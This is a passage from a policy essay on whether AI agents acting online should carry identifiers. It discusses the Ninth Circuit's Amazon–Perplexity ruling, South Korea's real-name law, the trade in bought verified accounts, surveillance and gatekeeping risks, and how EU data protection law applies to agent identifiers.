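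The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but the user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was only a tool. FindLaw reported that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September, so the ruling stands.

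The decision does not give agents a right to remain unidentified. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, so the user of an undeclared agent may be the one in breach. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

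Ropes & Gray also warn that a court might not reach the same result for an agent that contacts a site from its operator's servers. Operators therefore have a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers. But such an agent shows each site the user's network address and browser fingerprint, which can make the user easier to recognise.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an agent identifier? |
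|---|---|---|
| NIST's work | guidance | no, it recommends one |
| the intelligence community's identity system | planned pilots on government networks | not outside government |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | binding law | no, only notice that people are dealing with AI |
| Amazon's terms of service | contract | yes, agents must identify themselves as agents |
| the Ninth Circuit's ruling | binding, but only on what counts as access under anti-hacking law | no |

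### What South Korea's real-name law achieved

In 2007, South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments, and in 2009 the government extended the law to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. People could still post under a nickname, so the law worked rather like identity escrow, with each website holding the link between the nickname and the person.

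The measured benefit was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of posts in 2007 to about 13% in 2008. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) found a significant overall fall in abusive language, though the effect differed between groups of users. Some activity moved to services outside the rule. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than verify its users, but Koreans could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings.

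The law's risks became clear in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by the same company. South Korea had about 50 million people. Many Korean sites already asked for national registration numbers at sign-up, but the law gave them a legal reason to keep doing so. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined, and held that the harm to free expression outweighed the benefit.

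The comparison with agents is limited because the law was meant to stop insults, which people often write in anger and sometimes under their own names. Fraud takes planning, so the risk of being traced might deter it more. Even if identification deters nobody, a fraud victim can use the name to claim compensation. The Korean experience is better evidence about the risks of identification than about deterrence, because any rule that makes many services store records linking agents to people creates the same kind of target for hackers.

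### Verified accounts for sale

A dishonest principal can also buy a verified identity. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for 1 to 20 US cents each. University of Cambridge researchers found that, in the year to July 2025, passing a text-message check with a rented phone number cost an average of about $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Stricter rules on buying SIM cards probably explain some of the difference, which suggests that verification can make fake accounts much more expensive without ending the trade.

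The price of a new identity matters because it is what an operator must pay to return after a ban. If a scam agent earns $50 before services block it, a new identity at 26 cents barely reduces its earnings, and one at $5 still leaves $45. A check that requires a passport and a face scan should cost far more to defeat, but it also collects far more information about honest users.

An identifier bought in this way may lead to a false principal, who does not exist or whose documents were stolen, or to a borrowed principal, a real person who registered the agent for a fee or as a favour. Every signature is then valid and the trace works, but it ends at someone such as a student who sold a verification for $20 and knows nothing about the fraud. Attribution may reach only a front man, as He and colleagues concede, and this limitation applies to every scheme that relies on registration.

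Agents can borrow a person's identity without a criminal market, since NIST observes that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If an agent then books a trip, the records show that the traveller made the booking, even if the traveller never saw it. An agent's identity can be borrowed too. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, because the signature does not prove that an AI model is involved.

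A registry can discourage people from lending their registrations by limiting how many agents each person may register, so that anyone who sells a registration has one fewer for their own agents. Courts could also hold lenders responsible for what happens under their names. That would deter some sellers, but the liability would fall hardest on people who sold because they were poor or who carelessly lost a password.

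### Surveillance and control over access

Making identifiers compulsory to solve the selection problem strengthens the case against them. Governments have a reason to do this because a voluntary scheme misses the worst agents, but the requirement would also cover the agents that run everyone's errands. If agents come to handle most of people's reading, shopping and letters, whoever can link the agents' identifiers will know about people's illnesses, political interests and friendships. Splitting the link between two agencies, as China does, offers little protection from a government that controls both.

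Some critics would therefore require identifiers only for agents that work for companies and governments, and exempt personal agents unless a court intervenes. This would protect the traveller and still hold large organisations accountable. But a fraudster could claim to be running a personal agent, so services would still need their own checks before payments.

Another objection is that sites able to verify who runs each bot can shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid (EFF, 2026). Watchdogs are especially exposed, because they often need to look like ordinary customers. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity in court, describes how ProPublica's journalists used software that posed as a shopper without a Prime subscription. The journalists found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers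 who sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. A company that could recognise the testers could avoid detection by treating them well. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could measure how sites treat agents only because their software sometimes claimed to be a browser.

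The evidence that watchdogs are already losing access concerns legal threats more than identifiers. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had stalled, changed direction or ended. Over half of the researchers mentioned a fear of lawsuits. Requiring agents to identify themselves would make it easier to find out whom to threaten, but the survey did not measure that effect.

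Control over access also affects prices. EFF cites an estimate that travellers paid an extra $7.3 billion a year because airlines such as Southwest kept comparison services from showing their fares. Amazon's own shopping assistant covers only products sold on Amazon, so the company has a commercial interest in keeping out an agent that compares shops.

Much of the power to require identification may end up with the companies that check identifiers for everyone else. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* puts Cloudflare's share at roughly 20% of all websites. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that the company's new controls block agents by default, and many site owners will probably never change the setting. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries were responsible for the refusals they measured.

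Cloudflare has proposed a registry format that would let anyone publish a list of agents and their keys, so that websites could choose whose list to trust. This would help small operators only if sites used more than one or two lists. The same proposal lets each customer of AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, sign with a separate key. Cloudflare notes that this key doesn't identify individual users, but it would single out anyone who is the only user of a customer's agent.

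### The site owners' reply

Website owners reply that they pay for the traffic. Nottingham notes that a site can cheaply send out stored copies of some pages but has to generate others for each request, which can cost far more. He adds that some bots belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit. EFF accepts that AI bots sometimes slow sites down or take them offline, and that some sites can't afford better equipment. Amazon also told the court that it has to filter out AI visits before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

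These costs are real, but most don't justify a lasting identifier. A site owner who wants less traffic can limit requests, and the design by Rescorla and Barnes would allow this without recognising individual agents. Amazon has to tell agents from people to bill advertisers correctly, but it doesn't have to tell agents apart. Owners have a better case for identification when an agent logs in to a customer's account, because a mistake can lose the customer money that the owner may have to refund. Even then, the owner already knows who the customer is, and mainly needs to know that software is acting and what the customer has allowed it to do.

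### When an agent identifier is personal data

In the EU, a service that keeps agent identifiers may also have duties to the people behind the agents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a living person if someone could identify that person, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. The identifier doesn't need to contain a name. The regulation's preamble lists IP addresses, cookies and RFID tags among the identifiers that can single people out.

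Whether data is personal depends on who holds it, as two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show. In *Breyer* (2016), a website had only its visitors' changing IP addresses, while their internet providers knew the names. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the website if it had legal means of getting the names, for example through the authorities after an attack. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body had replaced people's names with codes before giving their comments to a consultancy. The court held that such data is not always personal for the recipient, who may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the EU body, which held the names, had to treat the data as personal and tell the people concerned that the consultancy would receive it.

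By this reasoning, a key that a million customers share is not personal data by itself. An identifier for the traveller's instance is personal data for the operator, which has the account, and for the airline once it has the booking. Whether a pairwise identifier is personal data for the clinic is less certain if the clinic holds only that identifier and a general question. An escrow system could make it personal data by giving the clinic a lawful way to obtain the name, which is what made the addresses personal data in *Breyer*. A design that makes agents easier to trace may thus bring more services under the GDPR. Identifiers of companies' agents usually fall outside the GDPR, unless they point to a particular employee or owner.

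A service that holds personal data needs a legal basis, such as a contract, consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must tell people what it collects and why, keep only what it needs, protect the data and delete it when the purpose ends. An airline that logs identifiers to prevent fraud therefore can't freely reuse them for advertising. If someone steals the logs, the airline normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. Health data has stricter rules, and the Court of Justice has applied them to information that reveals an illness only indirectly. An identifier stored with a question about treatment could count as health data.

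Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data or have it erased, although a service may keep what it needs for a legal claim, such as the signed record of a disputed booking. The regulation doesn't require a service to collect names just to answer these requests. If the clinic knows the traveller only by an agent's key, the traveller could have the agent sign a message with that key to show that the records are theirs. Someone who stole a copy of the key could do the same, so the clinic would need another check before releasing any information about an illness.
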